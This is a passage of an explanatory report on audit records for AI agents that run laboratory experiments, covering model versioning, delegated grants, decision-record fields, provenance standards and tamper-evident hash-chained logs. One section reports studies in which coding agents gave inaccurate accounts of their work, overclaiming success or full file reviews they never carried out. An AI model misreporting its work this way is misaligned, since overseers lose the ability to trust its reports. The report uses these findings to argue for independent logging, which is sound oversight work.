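A product name may cover several models. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which could run on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. An alias is a name that the provider points at whichever version is current, so the name in a laboratory log can stay the same while the model behind it changes. Chan and colleagues recommend a new system identifier whenever the underlying model changes. A fine-tuned model, one that has had further training, should also get a new identifier,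 with a link to the original. If the supplier in the invented case had followed this rule, the log would have shown a new identifier some time before experiment 37.

Large providers have commonly offered dated versions alongside aliases and announced when they would withdraw old versions. A laboratory should request a dated version and log both the name it requested and any name returned with the answer. It should also log the retirement date, since GLP archives can last for years and an inspector may find a version in the record that the provider no longer runs.

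Developers do not always update a model's published description when they release a new version. Chan and colleagues report that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated its system card, which describes the system and its testing, since the first release. A laboratory that used a newer version and filed the card with its records would have had a description of an earlier model.

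With a hosted model, the laboratory sends text to the provider's computers and receives text back. Because it never holds the weights, it cannot hash them, and it relies on the provider to report which version answered. In principle, a provider could change the model's numerical precision, add its own instructions or route some requests to a smaller model without changing the dated name. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches its description. They also describe a proposal to include a hash of the model's parameters in the agent's credential, so that any change to the model would invalidate the credential. But for a hosted model, the provider would have to compute that hash.

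A digital signature from the provider would show who made a statement about the model and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the statement was correct. Outside certifiers could check that, but their certificates are useful only if they actually make the checks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies and often skipped the checks it claimed to make. One study the paper cites found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

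A contract is probably more useful to a laboratory for now. The FDA's 2024 guidance recommends written agreements with IT service providers, and suggests that firms consider reviewing a provider's change-control procedures and tracking logs. The sponsor stays responsible for any regulatory duty that it has not lawfully transferred. A laboratory could ask a model provider for notice and a log of any changes to the model offered under a dated name. A small academic group may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. If it needs to be certain of the version, it may have to run an open model itself, even if a hosted one would be more capable.

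### From the chemist to a sub-agent

An agent identifier labels one running instance of an AI system, which is roughly a single chat session. The simplest version that Chan and colleagues describe has one part shared by every instance of the system and one part unique to each instance. The identifier can link to further information, such as past incidents, the agent that created this one and any agents this one has created.

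Ordinary access tokens do not provide those links. OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, lets a program act for a user at a particular service. But Chan and colleagues explained in 2025 that an OAuth token cannot connect a sub-agent's activities to the agent that created it. Otsuka and colleagues describe a newer method that issues "on-behalf-of" tokens with separate fields for the user and the agent. This would already improve a laboratory's records, which could name the chemist as the person behind the run without naming the chemist as the one who picked acetonitrile.

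Now suppose that the chemist had used two agents.

1. The chemist signs a grant that gives a lead agent the whole screen: toluene or acetonitrile, 60 to 120 °C, at most 96 experiments, ending on Friday evening.
2. On the third night the lead agent starts a sub-agent, and its harness signs a second grant: acetonitrile only, 60 to 120 °C, one experiment, ending at 3:00.
3. The sub-agent chooses 120 °C and sends the instruction at 2:14, with both grants attached.
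4. The robot's controller checks the signatures and confirms that the sender is the sub-agent in the second grant. It also checks that neither grant has expired, that the second stays within the first, and that the instruction falls within both.

*Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) proposes such a check, which follows an ordered chain of grants from the acting agent back to a trusted source. Each grant may narrow the permissions but never widen them, a rule called scope attenuation. If the sub-agent had asked for toluene or 130 °C, the controller would have refused.

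Identifying each agent in the record would not stop the controller from accepting experiment 37 or the vial from bursting. But the record would show the chemist the next morning that they had allowed acetonitrile at 120 °C, the lead agent had chosen acetonitrile, and the sub-agent had chosen the temperature. A record under the chemist's login would have identified neither agent. An on-behalf-of token would have identified the lead agent, but not the sub-agent if it had used the same token.

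Grants show what each agent had permission to do, which may differ from what another agent asked it to do. The lead agent might have told the sub-agent to "try the hottest setting", and the sub-agent then followed that instruction. The message is part of the sub-agent's prompt, so the laboratory needs both the prompt and the chain of grants to distinguish this case from one in which the sub-agent chose the setting itself.

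Scope attenuation also does not limit the total granted. The lead agent could start ten sub-agents with 96 experiments each, and every grant would stay within the chemist's limit. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) checks each request against both a per-transaction limit and a running total, then issues a single-use credential. The paper also describes Google's protocol for payments by agents, which uses a hash to tie a user's signed authorisation to the contents of one transaction. A laboratory that did the same could prevent anyone from attaching an approval for toluene at 80 °C to an instruction for acetonitrile at 120 °C.

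People may also have different roles in the chain. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent temporary authority that the owner can revoke early. In a laboratory where several chemists share one analysis agent, the agent could hold several grants at once. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent authorisation remains valid. That is convenient, but the log would have to record which chemist's grant the agent used for each experiment.

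### How much of this exists

Signed grants add little data or delay. The protocol in *AIP* (2026) adds 340 to 380 bytes for each delegation, so two delegations for each of 96 experiments would add about 65 to 73 kilobytes. In a test with several agents, the protocol accounted for 0.086 percent of the total delay. It also rejected all 600 attacks that its developers tried, but these covered only six categories, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle methods the developers did not think of.

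Standards are less advanced. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed them in April 2026 and found no production-ready way for every service along a chain to trace an agent's authority back to the original person. The security section of one leading draft still read "TODO Security". In October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a blog post by Booth (2026).

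A laboratory may not need to wait for a common standard. Different services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, which is one of the hard problems, but a laboratory that owns both the harness and the robot can write its own vocabulary in degrees Celsius and millilitres. It would still have trouble with a hosted agent that starts helpers on the provider's computers, because the laboratory may see only the final answer.

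The connection between the agent and the instrument is another weak point. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting the two. According to Otsuka and colleagues, an agent that has logged in to an MCP server can use every tool on it without a further check, and the logs are scattered among the tools. A tool call also carries no verifiable reference to the authorisation behind it. A heating block connected this way could log the instruction for 120 °C without linking it to the chemist's authorisation.

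One remedy is to put a gateway between the agent and the instruments. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes systems in which an intermediary holds the passwords, checks each request and carries it out, so the agent never has passwords to leak or reuse. Every instruction would pass through the gateway, so it is a sensible place to write the log.

Even with these measures, an identifier does not prove which agent acted. An attacker could attach a genuine identifier to a different agent, which Chan and colleagues call instance spoofing. They warn that relying heavily on identifiers could lead to false accusations against people who lack the means to challenge them, and they recommend that investigators also look for other evidence.

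### Copies of one model

Some would object that identity means little for software that anyone can copy. A person's name refers to one body with a continuous memory, but the same weights can run in thousands of places at once, often with no memory between sessions. Otsuka and colleagues treat all those copies as having the same identity at the level of the model. On this view, a run number for the agent behind experiment 37 adds nothing useful, since that run ended long ago and every other copy has the same weights.

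The laboratory should record which run made each decision, because copies with the same weights can make different choices. Each copy has its own history, tools and memory. Chan and colleagues compare an agent instance to a running program, which an operating system tracks by its process number. For example, all 20 Liverpool restarts used the same model, so a reader could not have told from the model's name which restart had proposed the winning combination.

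Aircraft have both kinds of identity. Two Boeing 747s can share a design, and the tail number links each to its own maintenance and incident history. In the laboratory, the chemist could use the run number to find the messages and results behind experiment 37. If the updated model turned out to have a general fault, the chemist could use the model version to find every other experiment that model had chosen.

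The laboratory also has to decide where one run ends and another begins. Chan and colleagues would count a regenerated answer as a new instance, but would tentatively let a saved session keep its identifier when a user reloads it. Under that scheme, a harness that asked the model for five proposals and sent one to the robot would create five instances, and the log should show which one supplied the instruction. If a chemist pasted an old session into a new one, the link between them would be lost unless someone recorded it.

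A model update during a run is harder to handle. The chemist's screen was one continuous task, so a single run number could have covered all 37 experiments even though the model changed before the last of them. The laboratory could start a new run whenever the version changes, but it may not learn of the change in time. Logging the version with every choice is safer, though with a hosted model the log is only as accurate as the provider's version name.

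## What a record of one experimental decision would contain

Even if the chemist knew which model and which run had chosen experiment 37, they would not know what else the agent could have tried, what data it had received, or whether the heating block got the temperature that the model proposed. A list of steps in order would not help much because, as Alnasir (2026) points out in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, a log showing that step B followed step A does not explain why the system chose B over C. Alnasir says a record of a decision should contain at least the model version, the input, the decision rule or threshold, and the resulting branch. If the model outputs a probability, its uncertainty may belong in the record too.

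That list suits a model that scores compounds and passes on those above a cutoff. A language model doesn't apply a written cutoff, so the closest substitute for the rule is the prompt and the model's explanation of its choice. Because a robot carries out the choice, the laboratory also needs a record of who allowed it, what command the equipment received and what happened next.

### Nine fields and their ALCOA terms

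| Field | What the laboratory keeps | ALCOA term most at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Options considered | The alternatives the agent named, or a note that it named none | Original |
| Option chosen | The proposal as the model produced it, before other software converts it | Original |
| Evidence relied on | The full input, with links to the measurements in it | Accurate |
| Stated reason | The explanation the model gave along with its choice | Contemporaneous |
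| Chooser | The run, model version and harness version | Attributable |
| Authority | The grant the agent acted under, its limits and its signer | Attributable |
| Approval or override | Who intervened, when, and what they saw on the screen; otherwise "none" | Attributable |
| Command sent | The instruction as the equipment received it, with units | Legible |
| Resulting measurement | The reading, its unit and time, and the instrument and its calibration | Accurate |

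The field for options considered is the hardest to fill. A statistical optimiser's software can save the next-best options with their scores. A language model may choose acetonitrile at 120 °C without mentioning any alternatives. The harness could require three candidates before every choice, but some of them might have played no part in the decision. If the agent names no alternatives, the laboratory should enter "none named" and refer to the range of conditions that the protocol allowed.

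"Evidence supplied" would be a safer label than "evidence relied on", because a saved prompt establishes what the model received but not what it used. The agents that Gupta and colleagues tested did just as well with shuffled results as with true ones, which suggests that an agent can receive results without using them. Any results that the model cites in its explanation can go on a separate line.

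The record should take the agent's stated reason from the same response as its choice. If the chemist asked the next morning why the agent had picked acetonitrile, the answer would come from a new model call, possibly to a different version, and the question might mention the burst vial. That would be like filling in the week's rat weights on Friday. An explanation saved at 2:14, before the vial burst, may still be wrong, but the accident could not have influenced it.

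If nobody approved the experiment, the approval field needs to say "none", because an empty field could also mean that the software lost the entry. If someone did approve it, the record should include what they saw, because a chemist shown only "Experiment 37 ready" has approved much less than one shown "acetonitrile, 120 °C, sealed vial".

Accuracy also has a narrower meaning for a decision than for a weight. A decision record is accurate if it matches what the agent received, proposed and sent, even if the decision was a bad one. A rat's recorded weight can be checked against its actual weight, but no instrument can measure whether the agent chose the right solvent.

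Some guidance already covers recording the reasons for an action. The World Health Organization's *Guideline on data integrity* (2021) describes an audit trail as a means of reconstructing the "who, what, when and why" of an action, and the OECD uses almost the same words for GLP laboratories. But both texts concern the creation, alteration or deletion of records, so the "why" most naturally means the reason for an edit. *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), which the European Medicines Agency drew up with the FDA, comes closer to covering experimental decisions. It applies to AI that generates or analyses evidence, including in non-clinical work, and calls for traceable documentation of "analytical decisions". The phrase could include the choice of an experiment, though it more readily suggests choices about how to analyse data, and the document doesn't list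 the fields a record should contain.

### Prompts and transcripts as raw data

A GLP laboratory may delete prompts and responses when a run ends unless they count as raw data. The FDA definition in Part 58 mentions neither, so they count only if they meet its two general tests, which concern where a record comes from and whether a reader needs it to evaluate the report.

A model's response meets the test of origin fairly easily, because choosing an experiment is an activity of the study and the choice of acetonitrile is first written down in the response. WHO describes raw data as the first capture of information, which also fits the response better than the instruction file the harness makes from it.

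A prompt mixes different kinds of record. The standing instructions usually predate the study and resemble a standard operating procedure, and GLP laboratories already keep every version of such procedures. The table of earlier yields copies data the laboratory holds elsewhere. But the assembled text, which reflects anything the harness dropped or rounded, may exist nowhere else. If the harness had misplaced a decimal point in the yield of experiment 12, the instrument's file would still be correct, and only the prompt would show that the model had worked from a wrong number.

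When a report claims to have found the best conditions, the reader needs to know how the agent searched for them. The agent might have abandoned toluene after one bad result, or repeated a single mixture until it got a good one. A report on a study whose design changes with its results will usually depend on choices like these, so the prompts and responses behind them should count as raw data. A reader doesn't need them to evaluate a report that only lists conditions and yields, because a reader can judge a yield measured at 120 °C without knowing why anyone chose that temperature. Similarly, no inspector expects a toxicologist to archive the thoughts that led to a dose.

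*Quo Vadis Raw Data*, a trade-magazine column in Spectroscopy, supports a broad reading of the definition that covers both a laboratory's observations and the data derived from them. The OECD also expects a laboratory to justify not treating an original record as raw data if the record fits the definition. Under that advice, a GLP laboratory could not let its agent's logs expire without writing down why they were not raw data.

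Part 58 allows an exact transcript to replace the original record, for example when someone transcribes a tape verbatim, then dates and signs the transcript as accurate. A complete, verified export of an agent's session could meet that standard, but a summary could not. Harnesses often shorten long sessions by replacing old messages with a summary. The laboratory then needs both the old messages and the shortened text, since the model chose experiment 37 on the basis of the shortened text.

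### Linking the fields with W3C PROV

The nine fields are more useful if software can follow the connections between them. *PROV-DM* (2013) is a general World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing how something came about. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a vial or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or what another agent does. People, organisations and running software can all be agents, so calling a program an agent does not imply that it could be legally liable.

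Named relations connect the types. For experiment 37, the main ones would be:

- the model call "used" the prompt;
- the proposal "was generated by" the model call and "was attributed to" the AI agent;
- the prompt "was derived from" the results of the first 36 experiments, among other things;
- the heating run "was associated with" the AI agent, with the protocol as its plan;
- the AI agent "acted on behalf of" the chemist.

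A program could follow these links back from the burst vial through the heating run, the command and the proposal to the prompt. It could also trace a faulty yield forwards to every later prompt that contained it. The same graph can include the supplier's update, because an agent can itself be an entity with a history. W3C also suggests that naming the plan helps a reader check what happened against what the agent was meant to do, as a quality assurance unit does with a protocol.

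PROV defines delegation so that whoever an agent acts for retains some responsibility for the outcome. Under that definition, the chemist who started the screen and went to bed would retain some responsibility for its results. But PROV is a data format, and it does not determine how much.

The standard also separates use from derivation, which helps with the problem of evidence. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting session used the paint, but the finished painting does not derive from it. Similarly, a laboratory can safely record that the model call used a prompt containing the result of experiment 12. It should record that the choice of acetonitrile derived from that result only if it has other evidence that the result influenced the model.

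### PROV-AGENT and the metal printer

The core PROV standard has no types for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It defines an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, and each tool use as an activity associated with that agent. A tool use can draw on one or more model calls. Each call uses a prompt and a particular model, with its name, provider and settings, and generates a response attributed to the agent. The agent's decision is an entity, like any other data, so it belongs to the same graph as the sensor readings that came before it and the work that followed.

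The researchers built this into Flowcept, an open-source program for recording provenance. A programmer puts a one-line marker above each tool in the agent's code, and Flowcept saves the tool's inputs and outputs whenever the tool runs. The programmer also routes calls to the language model through a wrapper that saves the prompt, the response and the model's settings.

The test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In the planned system, sensors collect data on each layer as the printer lays it down. A physics model running on a supercomputer predicts the effects of several possible settings for the coming layers, and another program scores each option. GPT-4o then picks one, using the scores, its earlier decisions and any guidance from users. Because each decision influences the next, one mistake could spread through a part with thousands of layers.

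Souza and colleagues show how five kinds of query would work on the resulting graph:

1. Trace a decision back to the earliest data behind it.
2. Show the options, scores and reasoning for a given layer.
3. Retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising decision.
4. Find the later steps that a decision influenced.
5. Find where bad data came from and how far they spread.

The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the queries ran on a workflow that imitated the planned one. The evaluation, which the researchers call preliminary, is good evidence that one graph can hold both an agent's decisions and the data around them, but it did not test whether an investigator could use the graph to find the cause of a real failure.

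The printer also makes the options easy to record, because a separate program lists and scores them before the language model chooses. The chemist's agent has no such list. To identify an agent, the first version of the software records only an ID and a name, although the design has room for version histories and further settings. The paper's sample code requests the model as "gpt-4o", with no date. Unless the laboratory also saved the version that the supplier returned, a record made this way would not have shown the supplier's update before experiment 37.

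### Actions and measurements in OpenSDL

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) starts from the equipment instead of the model and describes a framework with four parts. The Lab Action Model (LAM) is a proposed AI model that would control a robot arm and laboratory instruments together. OpenSDL passes commands to the devices and records events. Safe-SDL would check each command before it is sent and keep monitoring while it runs. L3-Bench is a plan for testing the whole system on tasks such as dilution and titration, in which the controller has to adapt to measurements during the experiment.

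The framework represents an arm movement as a series of control steps, and an instrument command as a call with five parts:

c = ⟨r, o, θ, δ, κ⟩

Here r is the role of the device, and o is the operation, which can be set, execute or read. θ holds the parameters with their units, and δ holds the rules for timeouts, retries and completion. κ is a key that prevents a repeated message from triggering the same action twice. For experiment 37, r would be "heater", o would be "set", and θ would include 120 °C and the heating time.

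Measurements carry their unit, sampling time, calibration version and a quality flag. The software also has to mark readings that are missing or out of date. Without those marks, a later reader could not tell whether the model ignored a pressure reading or never received it.

The proposed log has six types of event for each command: proposal, gate (the safety check), dispatch, acknowledge, complete and compensate (an attempt to recover from a failure). Every event includes the time from the controlling computer's clock, the time from the device, and the identifiers of the events that led to it. The software must save the proposal and the result of the check before it dispatches a new command. These separate entries are meant to distinguish a bad proposal from a blocked action or a faulty device.

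They would not have saved the vial, because the paper's sample description of a heater allows any temperature from 4 to 150 °C, so 120 °C would have passed. The sample safety formula limits temperature, contact force and the robot's distance from glassware. Zhang and colleagues state that chemical and pressure hazards outside the formula need separate controls and human approval.

The minimum fields also leave out two of the nine in the table above: the alternatives the model considered and its explanation of the choice. The "reason" in this log is the safety check's reason for approving or blocking a command. A laboratory could fill the gap by saving prompts and responses as PROV-AGENT does and linking them to OpenSDL's proposal events. Zhang and colleagues intend to align their format with PROV, which would make the two easier to join, but they have not yet built the export.

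The framework has no experimental results yet. Its developers have built the control engine, the device adapters and a database that stores commands, device events and the raw bytes exchanged with the equipment, all stamped with the time the computer received them. They have not trained LAM, and the six-event log and the safety monitor are still proposals. For now, the framework is useful as a careful list of what to record, but it does not show that such a record works in practice.

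### The record for experiment 37

The listing below combines the two approaches. It assumes that a single agent ran the screen, that the chemist had signed a grant like the one described earlier, and that the provider reported which model version answered. All the details are invented.

```
DECISION RECORD: EXPERIMENT 37
Thursday 12 November 2026

OPTIONS CONSIDERED
  toluene, 100 °C
  acetonitrile, 80 °C
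  acetonitrile, 120 °C

OPTION CHOSEN
  acetonitrile, 120 °C, 60 minutes, sealed vial
  02:14:05  model's full response saved as file R-037

EVIDENCE SUPPLIED
  yields of experiments 1-36, linked to instrument files
  full prompt (100,000 tokens) saved as file P-037, with hash
  boiling points: not in prompt; agent did not look them up

STATED REASON
  "Yield has levelled off near 61% in toluene at 80 °C.
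  A more polar solvent and more heat may raise it."

CHOOSER
  screening agent, run 0412, harness version 2.3
  model version 2026-11-11 (experiments 1-29: 2026-08-20)

AUTHORITY
  grant G-12, signed by the chemist on 9 November
  toluene or acetonitrile, 60-120 °C, at most 96 experiments
  expires 13 November, 18:00

APPROVAL OR OVERRIDE
  human approval: none given; grant G-12 does not require it
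  override: none
  02:14:06  automatic range check: passed

COMMAND SENT
  02:14:07  instruction queued: heat to 120 °C, hold 60 minutes
  02:22:30  heating block HB-2 accepts instruction

RESULTING MEASUREMENT
  02:37:10  HB-2 reads 120.2 °C (calibrated 2 November)
  yield: none
  07:50     chemist finds vial burst
```

The proposal, the queued instruction and the block's reading all show 120 °C. The chemist can therefore rule out a harness that corrupted the request and, if the calibration was sound, a block that overshot. The prompt contained no boiling points, and the agent did not check them. The chemist might then add a rule to the standing instructions or a limit to the next grant.

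The change of model version might explain the choice, but the old model might also have chosen acetonitrile at 120 °C after the same 36 results. To check, someone would have to run the saved prompt several times on both versions, which is possible only if the provider still offers the old one.

The listing consists mostly of pointers to files that hold most of the evidence. If the laboratory kept the one-page form but deleted P-037, nobody could check the summary. The laboratory also has to show that nobody altered the files later, for instance by linking their hashes in a chain.

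### Storage and the larger costs

The prompt is likely to be the largest text file in the record. At about 4 bytes a token, a 100,000-token prompt takes up about 0.4 MB. An agent that made 96 decisions a day, one every 15 minutes, would produce about 38 MB of prompts a day and 14 GB a year, so a one-terabyte drive would hold roughly 70 years of prompts.

Storage is a small cost even for agents that call the model many times for each experiment. If each of the Toronto agent's 465 tool calls had needed its own 100,000-token input, the prompts for the whole campaign would still have come to only 186 MB. Successive prompts also repeat much of the same text, so compression would shrink the total. Images and video would take far more space, but a laboratory that uses them as data has to store them anyway.

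Integration takes more work. Souza and colleagues note that some agent software already logs prompts and responses, but typically keeps them separate from the rest of the workflow. Someone has to connect those logs to the instruments, one device at a time, and make sure that run numbers, units and clocks agree. Most of the work that Zhang and colleagues list as unfinished is of this kind, including mapping their terms to PROV, writing adapters for SiLA 2 (a standard for connecting laboratory devices) and testing that the parts conform. The laboratory would also need to recheck the connections whenever a supplier changed an instrument's software.

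The records must also be easy to find. At 96 decisions a day, the archive would gain about 35,000 prompts a year. An inspector might ask for every experiment that the updated model chose, or every prompt that contained the faulty yield from experiment 12. The OECD expects electronic archives to have the same access control, indexing and quick retrieval as paper ones. In an answer posted in August 2026, it added that a laboratory using a relational database, which stores information in linked tables, must be able to reconstruct all the processing behind any derived data. The laboratory also needs a way to archive the database's contents. If it exported the prompts as loose files and lost the links between the tables, it might be unable to match each prompt to its experiment, even with all the text preserved.

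Loss of confidentiality may be the hardest of these drawbacks to control. A prompt can contain unpublished chemical structures, a client's methods and messages from staff. In a study under Part 58, FDA inspectors may copy any record that the rule requires the laboratory to keep, and the exemption for the quality assurance unit's findings would not cover prompts.

Zhang and colleagues propose publishing hashes or sanitised substitutes in place of proprietary protocols. This works for a public dataset, but an inspector needs to read the text itself. A redacted prompt would not be a true copy, because WHO requires a true copy to have the same information as the original. The laboratory would have to keep the full prompt under restricted access and label the redacted version as redacted.

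If a contract laboratory's agent remembers earlier work, a prompt from one client's study could include another client's results, and both would go into the same archive. Giving the agent a separate memory for each client would prevent this and take much less work than checking 35,000 prompts afterwards.

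## Keeping the log in time order, complete and unaltered

The record of experiment 37 can establish what happened only if its times are right, it includes everything relevant, and nobody has changed it since. Completeness is the hardest of these conditions to check.

### What the rules ask of the software

The audit-trail clause of Part 11 (eCFR) requires the software to "independently record" the time of each action and forbids it to "obscure previously recorded information". If a chemist corrects a heating time from 60 minutes to 90, the software must add the new value and keep the old one readable. On the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering's blog, Buta calls the clause one of the most under-implemented in regulated computing, because many teams log only who changed what and when.

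*Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) describes a notebook that both researchers and language-model agents write to. Its append-only trail records the user, time and item for every change, but not the numbers that users overwrite. In one study, someone had entered a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, while the stored instrument file gave 8.97. The entry did not include the version of the software that had read the file, and 62 percent of the files in the database had no hash. From the database alone, nobody could tell whether the file had changed, the software had changed, or the person had selected a different measurement.

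"Contemporaneous" has a plain definition in a US food-safety rule, eCFR's *§ 117.305 General requirements applying to records*, which requires records to be "created concurrently with performance of the activity documented". The rule does not apply to GLP studies, but its standard suits software well. The harness should save each event to permanent storage as it happens, and save each instruction before sending it. The laboratory then has to decide what the harness should do if a save fails. Refusing to heat a vial without a log entry is sensible, but shutdown commands need an exception because refusing to turn the heater off would be dangerous.

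Agents also make entries too quickly for time stamps rounded to the minute to preserve their order. In the notebook that Penkov and Shen studied, agents' entries typically came one or two seconds apart, compared with 9 to 23 seconds for people.

### Why the agent should not keep its own log

Evidence from software work suggests that the summary an agent writes when it finishes a task is an unreliable log, although it is the easiest kind to get. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written in real programming sessions. In 37 percent of them, at least one claim contradicted the agent's own records or went beyond what they supported. Overstated success was the most common fault among the classified cases. One agent reported that it had repaired a database, but its code discarded every instruction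 that was supposed to create the tables.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the report either claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files. The test was lenient, since reading a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. Laboratory agents may behave differently, but a chemist who relied on an agent's own account of 36 experiments would take a similar risk.

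Both teams could find these errors because other software had recorded what the agents did. Outsiders often lack such evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey centred on computational research, found that only 38 percent of 24 systems had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

The recorder should therefore be a separate program, running under an account that the agent cannot use. It should sit between the agent and the instruments and save each request and reply. The agent's actions would create entries, but the agent could not edit or delete them, or switch the recorder off. This is also the most natural reading of "independently record" when the operator is software.

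*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that intercepts every tool call. It saves the action the agent proposed, the checks that ran, any human approval, the command that ran and its effect. By design, it does not save the model's reasoning, partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it.

The agent's summary is still useful as a guide to the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) recommends presenting it as "one record among three", beside the agent's plan and the log of its actions, and linking any claim about an outcome to the action that verified it. If the agent reports that a vial reached 120 °C, the link should lead to a temperature reading, because a link to the command would show only that the agent had requested that temperature.

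### Putting several clocks in order

The agent, the harness and the heating block may each have their own clock. In the invented record, the model proposed 120 °C at 02:14:05 and the block accepted the instruction at 02:22:30. If the block's clock had been ten minutes slow, its entry would have read 02:12:30, and an inspector might have concluded that a person set the temperature by hand before the agent proposed anything.

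Regularly synchronising every device with one time source prevents most of these errors. But a correction can move a clock backwards, so that a later event gets an earlier time. The log that Zhang and colleagues propose therefore adds a monotonic clock, which only counts forwards. It also records how far each device's clock is from the reference and how fast it drifts. The order in which messages arrive is not enough, because a delayed message from one device can arrive after a later message from another. Their log solves this problem by linking events, so the block's acceptance would point to the queued instruction, and the instruction to the model's proposal, even if one of the clocks was wrong.

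### Detecting a changed entry

Append-only storage allows new entries but blocks changes to old ones. If the application alone enforces this rule, someone with direct access to the database may be able to bypass it. In Toronto, for example, the change to the injection limit went directly into the campaign record.

The OECD's *Position Paper on Good Laboratory Practice and IT Security* (2024) requires laboratories to protect data against unauthorised "back-end" changes by a database administrator, and suggests encrypting the data or keeping an encrypted copy. The database administrator must not also administer the application. In an agent-run laboratory, it would make sense to deny both roles to the agent and to whoever maintains it.

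A hash chain makes later edits detectable. For each entry rᵢ, the recorder computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h₀. Each hash depends on every entry up to that point.

The table shows this for four entries from experiment 37, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. Suppose someone later changes the proposal in the first entry from 120 °C to 80 °C, which would make the harness look responsible for the burst vial.

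| Entry | Original content | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14:05, model proposes 120 °C | 7c1e | 40b9 |
| 2 | 02:14:06, range check passed | a93f | d517 |
| 3 | 02:14:07, instruction queued for 120 °C | 52d0 | 0e6a |
| 4 | 02:22:30, heating block accepts instruction | e8b4 | 96c3 |

An inspector's program recomputes the first hash, gets 40b9 where the log has 7c1e, and reports a mismatch. Replacing the stored hash with 40b9 would only move the mismatch to entry 2, because the recorder calculated that entry's hash, a93f, from 7c1e. To make the log consistent again, the editor would have to replace all four hashes, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The chain would then end in 96c3 instead of e8b4. The inspector could detect the change if the study's sponsor had received e8b4 that night, but if nobody outside had a copy, the new chain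 would pass the inspector's check.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these limits by tampering with ten positions in a log of 10,000 artificial events. In their design, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so nothing in the chain protects the last entry. The chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing the change to the final entry each time. It detected none of the ten forks, in which two people receive different continuations of the same log. The forks were found only by comparing the log with an outside copy. The complete system raised no false alarms and took about 48 microseconds for a typical event, a negligible delay for a laboratory that runs an experiment every 15 minutes.

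### Proving that one entry belongs to the log

Checking a hash chain means going through the entries in order, which is awkward if a contract laboratory wants to show a client one experiment without revealing the others. A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. For the four entries above, the recorder would compute

root = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )

where a, b, c and d are the hashes of the individual entries. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the laboratory supplies the entry itself, d, and the combined hash of a and b. The client computes c from the entry, joins it to d, adds the other half and checks that the result matches the root.

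Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a year's log of 35,000 prompts, a proof would need 16 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 512 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took 3 kilobytes. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, already uses the same structure.

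The client still needs a root that the laboratory could not have replaced. One source is a timestamping authority, an outside service that receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. The laboratory sends only the hash, so the prompts stay private. With hourly stamps, the one at 03:00 would cover the proposal and the heating instruction for experiment 37. The chemist did not find the burst vial until 07:50, so the stamp would predate anyone's reason to change the record. Someone could still rewrite new entries undetected until the next stamp, and stamping more often would shorten this period.

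*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that readers of even a well-built internal log must rely on the organisation that runs it. Bindschaedler and colleagues place their roots on a public blockchain so that parties who never agreed on an auditor can still check them. They project a price of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, with one root for every 100 events. They accept that a timestamping authority may be simpler and cheaper when the parties have agreed on an auditor beforehand. A GLP laboratory normally knows its sponsor and regulator before a study begins, so it would rarely need a blockchain.

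A hash can reveal a change, but restoring the original text requires a backup. The OECD position paper expects laboratories to keep backups at a different site from the original data, on a different network and behind a different firewall, and to test restoring them. The laboratory remains responsible even if an outside company runs its IT security.

### Events that leave no entry

A hash chain preserves whatever enters it, including mistakes. In the notebook that Penkov and Shen audited, someone had recorded the thickness of a coating as 319.4 metres, and a hash chain would have preserved that error. Equipment can also log a success that did not happen. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for liquid-handling robots, warns of physical failures that the robot's own log will not flag. Once an intruder controls the recording computer, new entries are no longer trustworthy, although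 outside stamps still protect the older ones.

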